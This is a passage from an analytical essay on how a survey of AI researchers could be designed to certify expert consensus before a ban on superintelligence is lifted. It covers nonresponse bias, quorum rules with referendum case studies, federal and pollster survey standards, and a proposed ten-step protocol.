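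Paying more to people who ignored the first email rewards them for ignoring it. Researchers who found out could wait for the better offer in the next round. To avoid this, the surveyor could eventually pay everyone $200, which would add $30,000 to the cost in the worked example, or spend the extra money on calls and letters.

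## Should a researcher who does not answer count as a no?

Some researchers do not answer even after an expensive follow-up, so whoever designs a certifying survey has to decide beforehand how to count them. That decision also affects who answers, because employers and campaigners would know the rule and could ask people to take part or stay away accordingly.

### Who answers when the result matters

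Grace and colleagues kept the purpose of ESPAI vague, but a certifying survey couldn't do the same, because everyone would know what a yes might lead to. Hiding the purpose would also be hard to defend. The *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022) from the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, requires governments to tell voters what effect a referendum will have.

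Employees with shares in an AI company would have a financial reason to answer that most professors lack. That reason is weak for any one employee, because a single answer among thousands will almost never decide the result. The company has a stronger reason, and it might have hundreds of confident staff on the list whom it could remind daily until the survey closed. It could also advise staff with doubts not to answer, much as some employers forbade climate scientists to sign public statements.

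Suppose a list has 20,000 researchers, of whom 12,000 think superintelligence can be built safely and 8,000 do not. AI companies employ 4,000 of the 12,000.

| Who answers | Yes | No | Response rate | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of each side | 1,800 | 1,200 | 15% | 60% |
| The same, but companies get 80% of their confident staff to answer | 4,400 | 1,200 | 28% | 79% |
| The same again, but half of the doubters boycott the survey | 4,400 | 600 | 25% | 88% |
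| 80% of each side | 9,600 | 6,400 | 80% | 60% |

Everyone's opinion stays the same throughout this table, and only who responds changes. When the companies mobilize their staff, the response rate nearly doubles, but reported agreement is 19 points too high. If doubters also boycott the survey, the overstatement grows by another 9 points.

High stakes could also make the survey more accurate, if both sides got nearly everyone to answer. But a company would probably get more of its side to answer, because it can email all its staff, while many doubters would be scattered across universities that have no stake in the result.

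### One paper, one vote

One co-authored paper was enough for an invitation to ESPAI. Nobody had much reason to abuse that rule when an invitation was worth $50. If an invitation came with a say in whether to lift a ban, researchers could easily give a colleague a say by adding the colleague's name to a paper.

If researchers added four coauthors to each of 500 papers, out of roughly 12,000 that year, the list would gain 2,000 names. If all 2,000 answered yes, alongside the 1,800 yes and 1,200 no answers in the first row of the table, reported agreement would rise from 60 to 76 percent. Opponents of lifting the ban could pad the list too, and a company could keep doubters off it by publishing less of their work.

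The surveyor can prevent this by inviting only people who published before the government announced the survey, since nobody can join that group later. The Venice Commission recommends similar protections for electoral registers. The register should be public, and people should be able to appeal against mistakes, but polling station staff should not add names on election day. A surveyor could likewise publish the list, hear appeals and update old addresses without adding anyone who first published after the announcement.

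But a fixed list goes out of date. The field has grown so fast that a list closed when a ban began could miss most of the field ten years later. If the list closed shortly before each survey, people who expected the survey would have years to pad the list. The surveyor could make this harder by requiring papers in two different years and choosing the cut-off year at random from the previous five. Anyone padding the list would then have to keep doing so for years without knowing which years would count.

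### Three rules for silence

Now suppose that 15 percent of the 20,000 researchers answer and 95 percent of them say yes. That gives 2,850 yes answers, 150 no answers and 17,000 people who said nothing. A government could ignore the silence, require a minimum level of participation, or require a yes from some share of everyone listed. The thresholds here are only examples:

| Rule | Requirement | Result | Met? |
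|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore silence | 90% of answers are yes | 95% | Yes |
| Minimum participation | Half of the list answers, and 90% of answers are yes | 15% answered | No |
| Share of everyone listed | Half of the list says yes | 14% said yes | No |

The 14 percent is the response rate multiplied by the agreement among respondents (0.15 × 0.95). It is also the lower of the worst-case bounds described earlier, so requiring a share of everyone listed to say yes amounts to assuming that every researcher who didn't answer would have said no. The share of the list that says yes can't exceed the response rate. With 95 percent agreement among respondents, about 53 percent of the list would have to answer for half of the list to say yes.

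Leaving out people who did not answer assumes that those 17,000 would have agreed as often as the 3,000 who did. That assumption is risky in any survey, and more so after a company has spent weeks urging its staff to take part. Requiring a minimum level of participation seems like a sensible compromise, but opponents can exploit it by abstaining, as they have in referendums.

### Winning by staying home

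Many countries void a referendum if too few people vote, a rule known as a turnout quorum. The Venice Commission gives an example in which 48 percent of the electorate support a proposal, 5 percent oppose it and 47 percent don't intend to vote. With a 50 percent quorum, the proposal passes easily if its opponents vote, because turnout is 53 percent. If they stay home, turnout is 48 percent and the proposal fails.

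Italy voids referendums on repealing a law unless more than half of eligible voters take part. In June 2025, Italians voted on faster citizenship for immigrants and stronger job protections. According to NHPR's *Low turnout scuttles Italy referendum on citizenship* (2025), the governing parties asked their supporters to stay home instead of voting no. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni visited a polling station but pointedly didn't vote. Turnout was 30.6 percent, according to Gulf News' *Italian citizenship referendum and job protections fails because of low turnout*, so all the measures failed, even though more than 80 percent of voters backed the job measures and about 65 percent backed the citizenship measure.

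The boycott may not have changed the outcome on citizenship. Only about 20 percent of the electorate voted yes, so if enough opponents had turned up to meet the quorum, they would have won anyway. By contrast, the quorum decided the result of a 1999 referendum on Italy's electoral law. Ninety-two percent of valid votes were yes, but turnout was 49.6 percent, about 207,000 voters short of the quorum. If that many more people had turned up, the proposal would have passed even if they had all voted no.

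NHPR reports that eight of nine Italian referendums met the quorum between 1974 and 1995, but only four of 34 have done so since. Abstention has also been high in recent Italian elections, so boycotts may explain only part of the decline. Italy's constitutional referendum in March 2026 had no quorum, so opponents of the government's judicial reform had to vote to stop it, and they won. Rogal (2026), in *Meloni admits defeat as Italians reject judicial reform in major referendum*, put turnout at nearly 59 percent, while Verfassungsblog's *No, Grazie* (2026) gives 55.7 percent. The subject was different, so the missing quorum can't fully explain the higher turnout.

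Broader comparisons support the same conclusion. Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2008), in *Referendum Design, Quorum Rules and Turnout*, found that turnout quorums raised abstention by more than 10 percentage points in referendums held between 1970 and 2007 in what are now European Union countries. Herrera and Mattozzi, in *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda*, concluded from a mathematical model that when turnout falls short of a quorum, it might often have exceeded that level if there had been no quorum.

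Removing the quorum would not prevent every boycott. *On the determinants of referendum boycotts in Europe* (2026) covers 223 referendums and found that boycotts were more likely where there was a quorum. But only 13 of the 61 boycotts were mainly attempts to keep turnout below the quorum, and many others were protests against authoritarian governments or unfair votes. Researchers who thought a certifying survey was rigged might boycott it under any rule.

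Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg (2019), in *What are the best quorum rules?*, tested several rules on 216 students in Heidelberg. In groups of nine, the students were randomly assigned to support or oppose a change, and each decided how much they would pay to vote. A turnout quorum required four votes in total. An *approval quorum* required three votes for the change, and a *rejection quorum* let four votes against it block the change regardless of how many people supported it. The table shows how often the opponents would win:

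| Supporters and opponents | No quorum | Turnout quorum | Approval quorum | Rejection quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 6 | 89% | 84% | 93% | 96% |
| 4 and 5 | 66% | 61% | 70% | 81% |
| 5 and 4 | 34% | 38% | 38% | 52% |
| 6 and 3 | 11% | 22% | 15% | 20% |

The turnout quorum made the wrong side more likely to win in every row. Opponents of the change voted much less under this quorum, and their chance of voting fell from 46 to 25 percent when they expected to be narrowly outnumbered. Supporters often voted more, which sometimes let them win when they were the minority. The approval quorum helped opponents by a steady 4 points and hardly changed who voted.

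An earlier experiment was less favorable to approval quorums. *Experimental evidence that quorum rules discourage turnout and promote election boycotts* (Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg, 2015) found that both kinds of quorum led to boycotts, though the turnout quorum had a larger effect. The 2019 experiment added a small reward for voting, to represent people who vote out of duty. A paid survey is closer to that design, because $50 is a reason to answer under any rule. But one vote often decides the result in a group of nine, whereas a boycott among 20,000 researchers would need an organizer, as it did in Italy.

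A certifying survey with a minimum participation rule would be open to the same tactic. Suppose the rule requires half of the 20,000 researchers to answer and 90 percent of them to say yes. If 9,500 confident researchers and 900 doubters answer, participation is 52 percent, agreement is 91 percent and the survey supports lifting the ban. The doubters, who make up less than 5 percent of the list, could block that result by not answering, because participation would then be only 47.5 percent.

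A boycott is useful only to a group of doubters too small to win by answering. If more than about 1,050 of them answered, agreement would fall below 90 percent and they would win without a boycott. During a boycott, taking part would also suggest that a researcher was confident, so an employer who learned who had answered could guess those researchers' opinions.

The government could remove the incentive to stay away by replacing the minimum level of participation with a requirement that at least 45 percent of the list say yes, while still requiring 90 percent of answers to be yes. Any survey that meets both current requirements already has a yes from at least 45 percent of the list (half of 90 percent). In the example, 47.5 percent of the list says yes whether or not the doubters answer, so they could not make the survey fail by staying away. Each no would still count in the 90 percent test,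 which would give doubters a reason to take part.

### When indifference keeps the ban

The Venice Commission advises against turnout quorums and, in most cases, approval quorums too. It warns that an approval quorum can make change excessively difficult, and that a majority who win the vote but miss the quorum will feel cheated. In Scotland in 1979, 52 percent of voters supported a Scottish assembly, but the law required a yes from 40 percent of the whole electorate. With that level of support, turnout would have had to reach 77 percent to meet the requirement. The Bennett School (2018), a public policy institute at Cambridge, describes the defeat as highly contentious for years afterward.

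The Venice Commission does accept approval quorums for matters of fundamental constitutional significance, such as secession, and suggests a qualified majority as an alternative. Lifting a ban on superintelligence is arguably at least as serious.

The best argument for requiring yes answers from a set share of everyone listed is that it needs no assumptions about researchers who don't answer. If half of the list says yes and means it, at least half of the list agrees, regardless of who else was persuaded to answer or stay away. A company could still urge its confident staff to answer, but the share of sincere yes answers could not exceed the share of researchers who are confident, which is 60 percent in the first example.

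However, the rule counts a researcher who deleted the email unread as an opponent. The highest response rate in the large surveys of AI researchers was 22 percent, so even if every respondent had agreed, only 22 percent of those invited would have said yes. Doran and Zimmerman's climate survey would also have failed, because only 25 percent of the scientists invited responded and agreed.

More people would presumably answer a survey that could help lift a ban, but nobody knows how many more. Repeating the survey the following year might not help. If researchers ignored the first one because they were busy or uninterested, they would probably ignore the next one too. The ban could then continue indefinitely even if hardly anyone supported it.

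Bad addresses would cause a similar problem. In 2023, ESPAI had working addresses for about 85 percent of the names it collected. If all of those people had answered a certifying survey and 90 percent had said yes, the yes answers would have come from 76 percent of the list, too few to meet a requirement of 80 percent. Opponents could also make certification harder by adding people who never answer surveys to the list. Adding 2,000 such names to a list of 20,000 would raise the number of yes answers needed for half of the list from 10,000 to 11,000.

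A rejection quorum avoids counting indifference as opposition. The ban would stay if, say, 5 percent of everyone listed answered no, which gives doubters a clear reason to take part. In the case with 95 percent agreement, only 150 researchers, or 0.75 percent of the list, said no, too few to keep the ban. But this rule would miss doubters who stay silent because they fear their employer or never saw the invitation.

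Counting silence as a no is therefore reasonable only if the surveyor can get most people to answer. If the survey went out by mass email and 15 percent responded, this rule would make the ban practically permanent. The rule might be workable with a small random sample and intensive follow-up. If 70 percent of the sample answered and 90 percent of them said yes, 63 percent of everyone invited would have agreed, and indifferent researchers could no longer decide the result just by not answering.

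## What standards would a survey need before it could help lift a ban?

Nobody has written standards for a certifying survey, but government statisticians, pollsters and judges in the United States all have rules for deciding how much to trust a survey. ESPAI 2023 meets them fairly well. A certifying survey would have to do much better, because these rules mostly call for examining and disclosing possible bias, without setting a limit on how much is acceptable.

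### Rules for government surveys

US federal agencies must follow *Standards and Guidelines for Statistical Surveys* (2006), issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget. Before starting a survey, an agency must write down which decisions the survey will inform and how precise the results need to be. It must also draw its sample using a method that lets it calculate sampling error, or justify using another method.

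The agency should analyze nonresponse bias if fewer than 80 percent of the eligible people in the sample respond, or if the response rate for a single question is below 70 percent. The sampling frame should ideally cover more than 95 percent of the target population, overall and in each major group. If it covers less than 85 percent, the agency should evaluate how much the gap could bias the results.

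An agency can still publish a survey with a response rate below 80 percent, but it must first check for bias and decide for itself whether the results are good enough. According to the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's page *Nonresponse Bias Subcommittee*, agencies and others have produced hundreds of nonresponse bias analyses since 2006. Their methods varied so widely that the committee issued a guide to best practice in 2023.

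Some agencies are stricter. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) *Statistical Standards* set the level at 85 percent and require the analysis before the agency releases any data. They also warn that a follow-up sample may be less useful if under 70 percent of its members respond.

### What pollsters must disclose

AAPOR's *Disclosure Standards* require researchers to define the population they studied and state whether they used a probability-based method to select the sample. An earlier revision of its code added requirements to disclose who paid for the survey, what incentives people received, how much of the target population the frame covers and how the researchers developed their weights, according to Research Live's *Poll transparency top priority in AAPOR code revision*.

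These disclosure rules help readers judge a survey, but a bad survey can comply with all of them. A company could pay for a survey of its own staff, get a 2 percent response rate and still comply by reporting those facts.

The current code, which AAPOR (2026) revised in June, also recognizes participants' right to be told honestly how researchers will use data that could identify them. That would matter to an employee of a frontier company deciding whether to answer no.

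### Surveys of scientists in court

American courts have occasionally used surveys of experts to decide whether scientists generally accept a theory or technique. This is the closest legal precedent for a certifying survey. *Reference Guide on Survey Research* (Diamond, Kugler and Druckman, 2025) describes two examples. Courts, including the Supreme Court in 1998, relied on several surveys with inconsistent results when they concluded that scientists did not generally accept lie detector tests. In 2006, a New York court let an expert testify about the reliability of eyewitnesses, partly because a survey had shown that others in the field accepted the findings.

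The guide is a chapter in the fourth edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which the National Academies and the Federal Judicial Center publish for judges. In it, Diamond and colleagues write that a survey of this kind must reflect "a representative group of recognized experts" who answered questions about the relevant issue. They set no minimum response rate, because a representative sample matters much more than a high response rate. But they expect whoever presents the survey to have evidence about how nonresponse could have affected the results.

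That evidence can be weak. In the eyewitness case, the respondents had published enough to look like a "blue-ribbon group of leading researchers". This is a good reason to take their opinions seriously, but leading researchers who didn't respond could still disagree with them.

Courts also look at why someone ran the survey. Diamond and colleagues note that a survey not run for the lawsuit is less likely to favor one side, but may ask the wrong question or the wrong people. If ESPAI were used as evidence about a ban, it would have the same strength and weakness. Its organizers had no ban to lift when they designed it, but they never asked whether superintelligence could be built safely.

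The rules conflict over what to tell respondents. Diamond and colleagues recommend that respondents not know a survey's purpose or sponsor, but federal agencies have to explain why they are collecting the information and how they will use it. A certifying survey would have to follow the federal rule, since its purpose would be public anyway.

### How does ESPAI 2023 measure up?

ESPAI is a useful test case for these rules, although none of them bound it, because it was not a government survey, legal evidence or an attempt to certify anything.

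| Standard | What ESPAI 2023 did |
|---|---|
| Analyze bias if under 80% respond | 15% responded, and the team compared respondents with nonrespondents in public records |
| Cover over 95% of the target population, and evaluate bias below 85% | Found addresses for 92% of the authors |
| Analyze bias if under 70% answer a question | 96% answered the average question |
| Test the questionnaire | Tried new questions on AI researchers and students, and ran a pilot |
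| Follow up a random sample of nonrespondents if response is low | Looked up 589 of them but did not obtain their opinions |
| Disclose funding, methods and incentives | Published all three, along with the questions and anonymized data |
| Represent recognized experts on the relevant issue | Invited published AI researchers, few of them safety specialists |

Grace and colleagues also preregistered their analysis and got approval from an ethics committee at the University of Bonn. Their funders were Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both of which support work on AI risk. Disclosing the funders is enough for AAPOR, but a company that wanted a ban lifted would probably object to the same funders paying for a certifying survey.

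ESPAI is a careful and open survey with a low response rate. Its most important gap is the lack of opinions from nonrespondents. The follow-up sample that the federal guidelines recommend could have provided them.

### From formulas to requirements

Suppose a government wants to be sure that at least 80 percent of the researchers on a list think superintelligence can be built safely. That figure is an illustration, since nobody has agreed on a threshold, and it is unrelated to the 80 percent response rate in the federal guidelines.

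The strictest test assumes nothing about people who don't answer, so it uses the lower of the worst-case bounds:

response rate × observed agreement ≥ 80%

Even if every respondent agrees, 80 percent of the people invited have to respond. The required response rate rises to about 84 percent if 95 percent of respondents agree, and to 89 percent if 90 percent agree.

In practice, the requirement would be higher still. A random sample of 1,000 researchers has a margin of error of between 2 and 3 points, so about 82.5 percent of the sample would have to say yes. If the list covers only 95 percent of the target population, the people missing from it could also disagree. And if 4 percent of those who take the survey skip the safety question, as in ESPAI, more people have to take it. Allowing for all three, if 95 percent of those who answer the question agree, about 95 percent of the sample would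 have to take the survey, a response rate that any voluntary survey could probably not achieve.

A government could instead assume a limit on the response ratio, meaning how many times as likely confident researchers are to answer as doubters. The earlier formula for the ratio then gives the agreement it would need to see among respondents:

| Highest response ratio assumed | To show 50% agree | To show 80% agree | To show 90% agree |
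|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 86% | 93% |
| 2 | 67% | 89% | 95% |
| 3 | 75% | 92% | 96% |
| 5 | 83% | 95% | 98% |

With an 80 percent threshold, the government could accept 111 noes out of 1,000 answers if it assumed a ratio of 2, but only 47 if it assumed a ratio of 5.

A limit of 2 would be reasonable for a survey like ESPAI, where worried researchers were probably 1 to 1.5 times as likely to respond as dismissive ones. But a certifying survey could attract organized campaigns. In the earlier example, where AI companies mobilized their staff and half of the doubters boycotted the survey, 37 percent of confident researchers responded, compared with 7.5 percent of doubters, a ratio of 4.9. A government that expects campaigning should therefore plan for a ratio of 5 and require 95 percent agreement.

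A high response rate makes that assumption much safer. If 76 percent respond and 95 percent of them agree, the ratio can't exceed about 7, so the assumed limit of 5 rules out only a few extreme cases.

### The costs of two errors

A government can make the mistake of lifting the ban when superintelligence cannot be built safely (*false certification*) or of keeping the ban when superintelligence can be built safely (*false refusal*). False certification could happen because the survey overstated expert agreement, or because it measured agreement correctly and the experts were wrong. Better sampling only helps with the first cause.

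Let *p* be the probability that superintelligence can be built safely, *C* the cost of false certification and *R* the cost of false refusal. Lifting the ban has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*, and keeping it has an expected cost of *p* × *R*. Lifting the ban is the better choice only if:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *R*)

If wrongly certifying AI as safe is as bad as wrongly keeping the ban, the government should lift the ban once AI is more likely to be safe than not. If wrongly certifying it is 99 times as bad, the government should wait until it is 99 percent sure that AI is safe.

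In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues call even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable. By this formula, they consider false certification at least nine times as bad as false refusal. They probably consider it far worse, because they point out that the nuclear industry and others guard against disasters hundreds of times less likely. With a threshold of 0.1 percent, false certification would be 999 times as bad.

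They also list the downsides of a halt, which could last decades. The world would go without useful AI, industry and financial markets would lose money, the United States would give up its technological lead, and the enforcement system could create opportunities for authoritarian rule. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure most diseases would consider false refusal much more harmful than they do and accept a lower *p*.

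If 80 percent of researchers say yes, the chance that they are right (*p*) could be well above or below 80 percent. To infer *p* from the survey result, a government would have to estimate how often a survey would pass if the technology were safe and how often it would pass if it weren't. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that safe and unsafe are equally likely before the survey.

| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
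|---|---|---|
| Survey passes if the technology is safe | 60% | 30% |
| Survey passes if it is unsafe | 5% | 1% |
| Overall chance of false certification | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Overall chance of false refusal | 20% | 35% |
| Chance that it is safe, given a pass | 92% | 97% |

The strict threshold makes false certification 2 percentage points less likely and false refusal 15 percentage points more likely, so it is worth using if false certification is more than 7.5 times as bad as false refusal.

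Even after passing the strict test, the technology has a 3 percent chance of being unsafe, which many people would find intolerable. Technical evidence could reduce that chance. If technical testing had already made the government 95 percent confident that the technology was safe, passing the same survey would raise its confidence to 99.8 percent, provided the survey was still as good at telling safe technology from unsafe.

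A false refusal does less harm if the government can repeat the survey soon, but each repetition gives an unsafe technology another chance to pass. Suppose an unsafe technology has a 5 percent chance of passing each year, independently of earlier years. Its chance of passing at least once in ten years is about 40 percent. If it has to pass two years in a row, that chance falls to about 2 percent. Requiring two passes would help much less if the same people failed to respond every year, because each survey would then have the same bias.

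### A protocol for a certifying survey

The following design combines the existing standards with the calculations above. Its numbers are suggestions, and a government that weighs the two errors differently would choose others.

1. The government defines the target population, the question and the result it will accept before anyone starts the survey. It also defines "safely", for example as less than a stated chance of catastrophe. That chance shouldn't be tiny, because people estimate small probabilities badly. Grace and colleagues mention an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked.

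2. The surveyor lists three groups: authors at the main AI conferences, technical staff of frontier companies, and safety specialists. Everyone on the list must have qualified before the government announced the survey. The surveyor aims to cover 95 percent of each group, which would require the companies to hand over staff lists, and publishes an estimate of who is missing.

3. The surveyor draws a separate random sample from each group, with perhaps 1,000 authors, 600 company staff and 400 specialists. If 70 percent answer and 90 percent of them agree, the margins of error from chance are between 2 and 4 points. Paying $200 to everyone who answers would cost $280,000.

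4. An independent body runs the survey, without money from AI companies or groups that campaign for or against the ban. A single government would be a poor choice. The Office of Management and Budget has to approve any survey that a US federal agency sends to ten or more members of the public, so the White House could block one it disliked. Even scientific and judicial bodies can come under political pressure. In February 2026, the Federal Judicial Center removed the climate chapter from its manual for judges after more than two dozen Republican attorneys general objected, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash* (2026). The National Academy of Sciences later withdrew the chapter too, according to Scientific American's *National Academy of Sciences pulls climate chapter from judges’ manual*. A group of scientific academies from several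 countries would be harder to pressure.

5. The surveyor rehearses the entire survey on a separate sample, as the federal guidelines suggest for highly influential surveys. The rehearsal should include researchers who have already stated their views on AI safety in public. Their response rates would give an early estimate of the response ratio.

6. The surveyor registers the analysis in advance, including the response rate formula, the weights and the response ratio it will assume. With a ratio of 5 and a threshold of 80 percent, at least 95 percent of respondents have to agree, after allowing for the margin of error. In addition, at least 60 percent of everyone sampled has to say yes. A minimum response rate would be simpler, but opponents could exploit it by staying away.

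7. The invitation explains what the survey is for and promises that no employer will see anyone's answers. After the first wave, the surveyor pursues a random follow-up sample with letters, calls and larger payments. If 20 percent answer at first and 70 percent of the follow-up sample answer later, the weighted response rate is 76 percent.

8. The surveyor reports safety specialists and frontier staff separately, and the survey fails if agreement in either group is below 80 percent, so that the much larger group of authors can't outvote them.

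9. The surveyor publishes the worst-case bounds, the response ratio at which the result would fail, and the anonymized data. If exactly 95 percent of respondents agree, the result fails at any ratio above 4.75. Since a few hundred specialists may be easy to identify, the public data should leave out details such as employer and year of PhD.

10. The surveyor repeats the survey a year later with a new sample, and the government considers lifting the ban only if both surveys pass. The surveys continue afterward, because new evidence could change researchers' minds.

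This protocol can still produce the wrong result. Suppose that 75 percent of researchers are confident, and that 80 percent of them answer but only 20 percent of the doubters do. The ratio of the two response rates would be 4, and reported agreement would be 92 percent. The protocol would correctly reject this result, while a rule that assumed a ratio of 3 would barely accept it. If half of the doubters who would have answered joined a boycott instead, the ratio would rise to 8 and reported agreement to 96 percent. The survey could then pass by mistake, even though the true level of agreement, 75 percent, is less than the government wanted. Only the strictest test, which assumes nothing about the views of people who don't respond, would fully prevent this.

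### Could a survey ever be enough?

One position is that no survey can certify safety, because expert agreement doesn't make a technology safe. None of the sources here states this outright, but several support parts of the argument. Diamond and colleagues warn that surveys are unlikely to predict accurately when people have little experience of the subject or the question is far removed from reality. A question about a superintelligence that nobody has built fits that description. Grace and colleagues write that AI experts' predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth". In their 2023 survey, researchers gave machines a 50 percent chance of outperforming humans at every task within 17 years when asked for a date, but within 34 years when asked for the probability by a given date.

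This is a strong argument against relying on a survey alone. A survey is still useful, because the Statement on Superintelligence asks for scientific consensus, and a survey can measure consensus even when the experts are wrong.

A survey could instead be one necessary test alongside technical evidence. Scher and colleagues come closest to this position, since a consensus is only one of several conditions they suggest for lifting the restrictions. Grace and colleagues similarly call expert predictions "one important piece of the puzzle". The survey would be a check on the technical case. A company might present impressive test results while dozens of specialists knew of a failure that the tests had missed. Those specialists could say so anonymously, and a low result would give the government reason to investigate.

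The opposite worry is that standards this strict would make a ban permanent. The debate guide makes a similar argument about the Statement's conditions, though apparently nobody has applied it to survey standards. The argument is quite persuasive, because the response rate would have to be far higher than in past surveys of AI researchers, and safety specialists would have to agree too. Even the consensus on climate change might have missed the protocol's 95 percent requirement, since two of the main surveys found only 82 and 85 percent agreement overall.

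Climate specialists passed that level, so a scientific field can reach it. A government could also make the test easier without ignoring nonresponse. If the rehearsal and follow-up sample showed that confident researchers were at most 1.5 times as likely to answer as others, 86 percent agreement among respondents would be enough to show that 80 percent of the list agreed.

The second position is the most defensible of the three. It would make lifting a ban slow, and a field that remained divided could keep one in place for decades. Whether that delay is acceptable depends mostly on how much worse false certification would be, which survey methods can't determine. A legislature that thought the standards too strict could still change them or end the ban by an ordinary vote.
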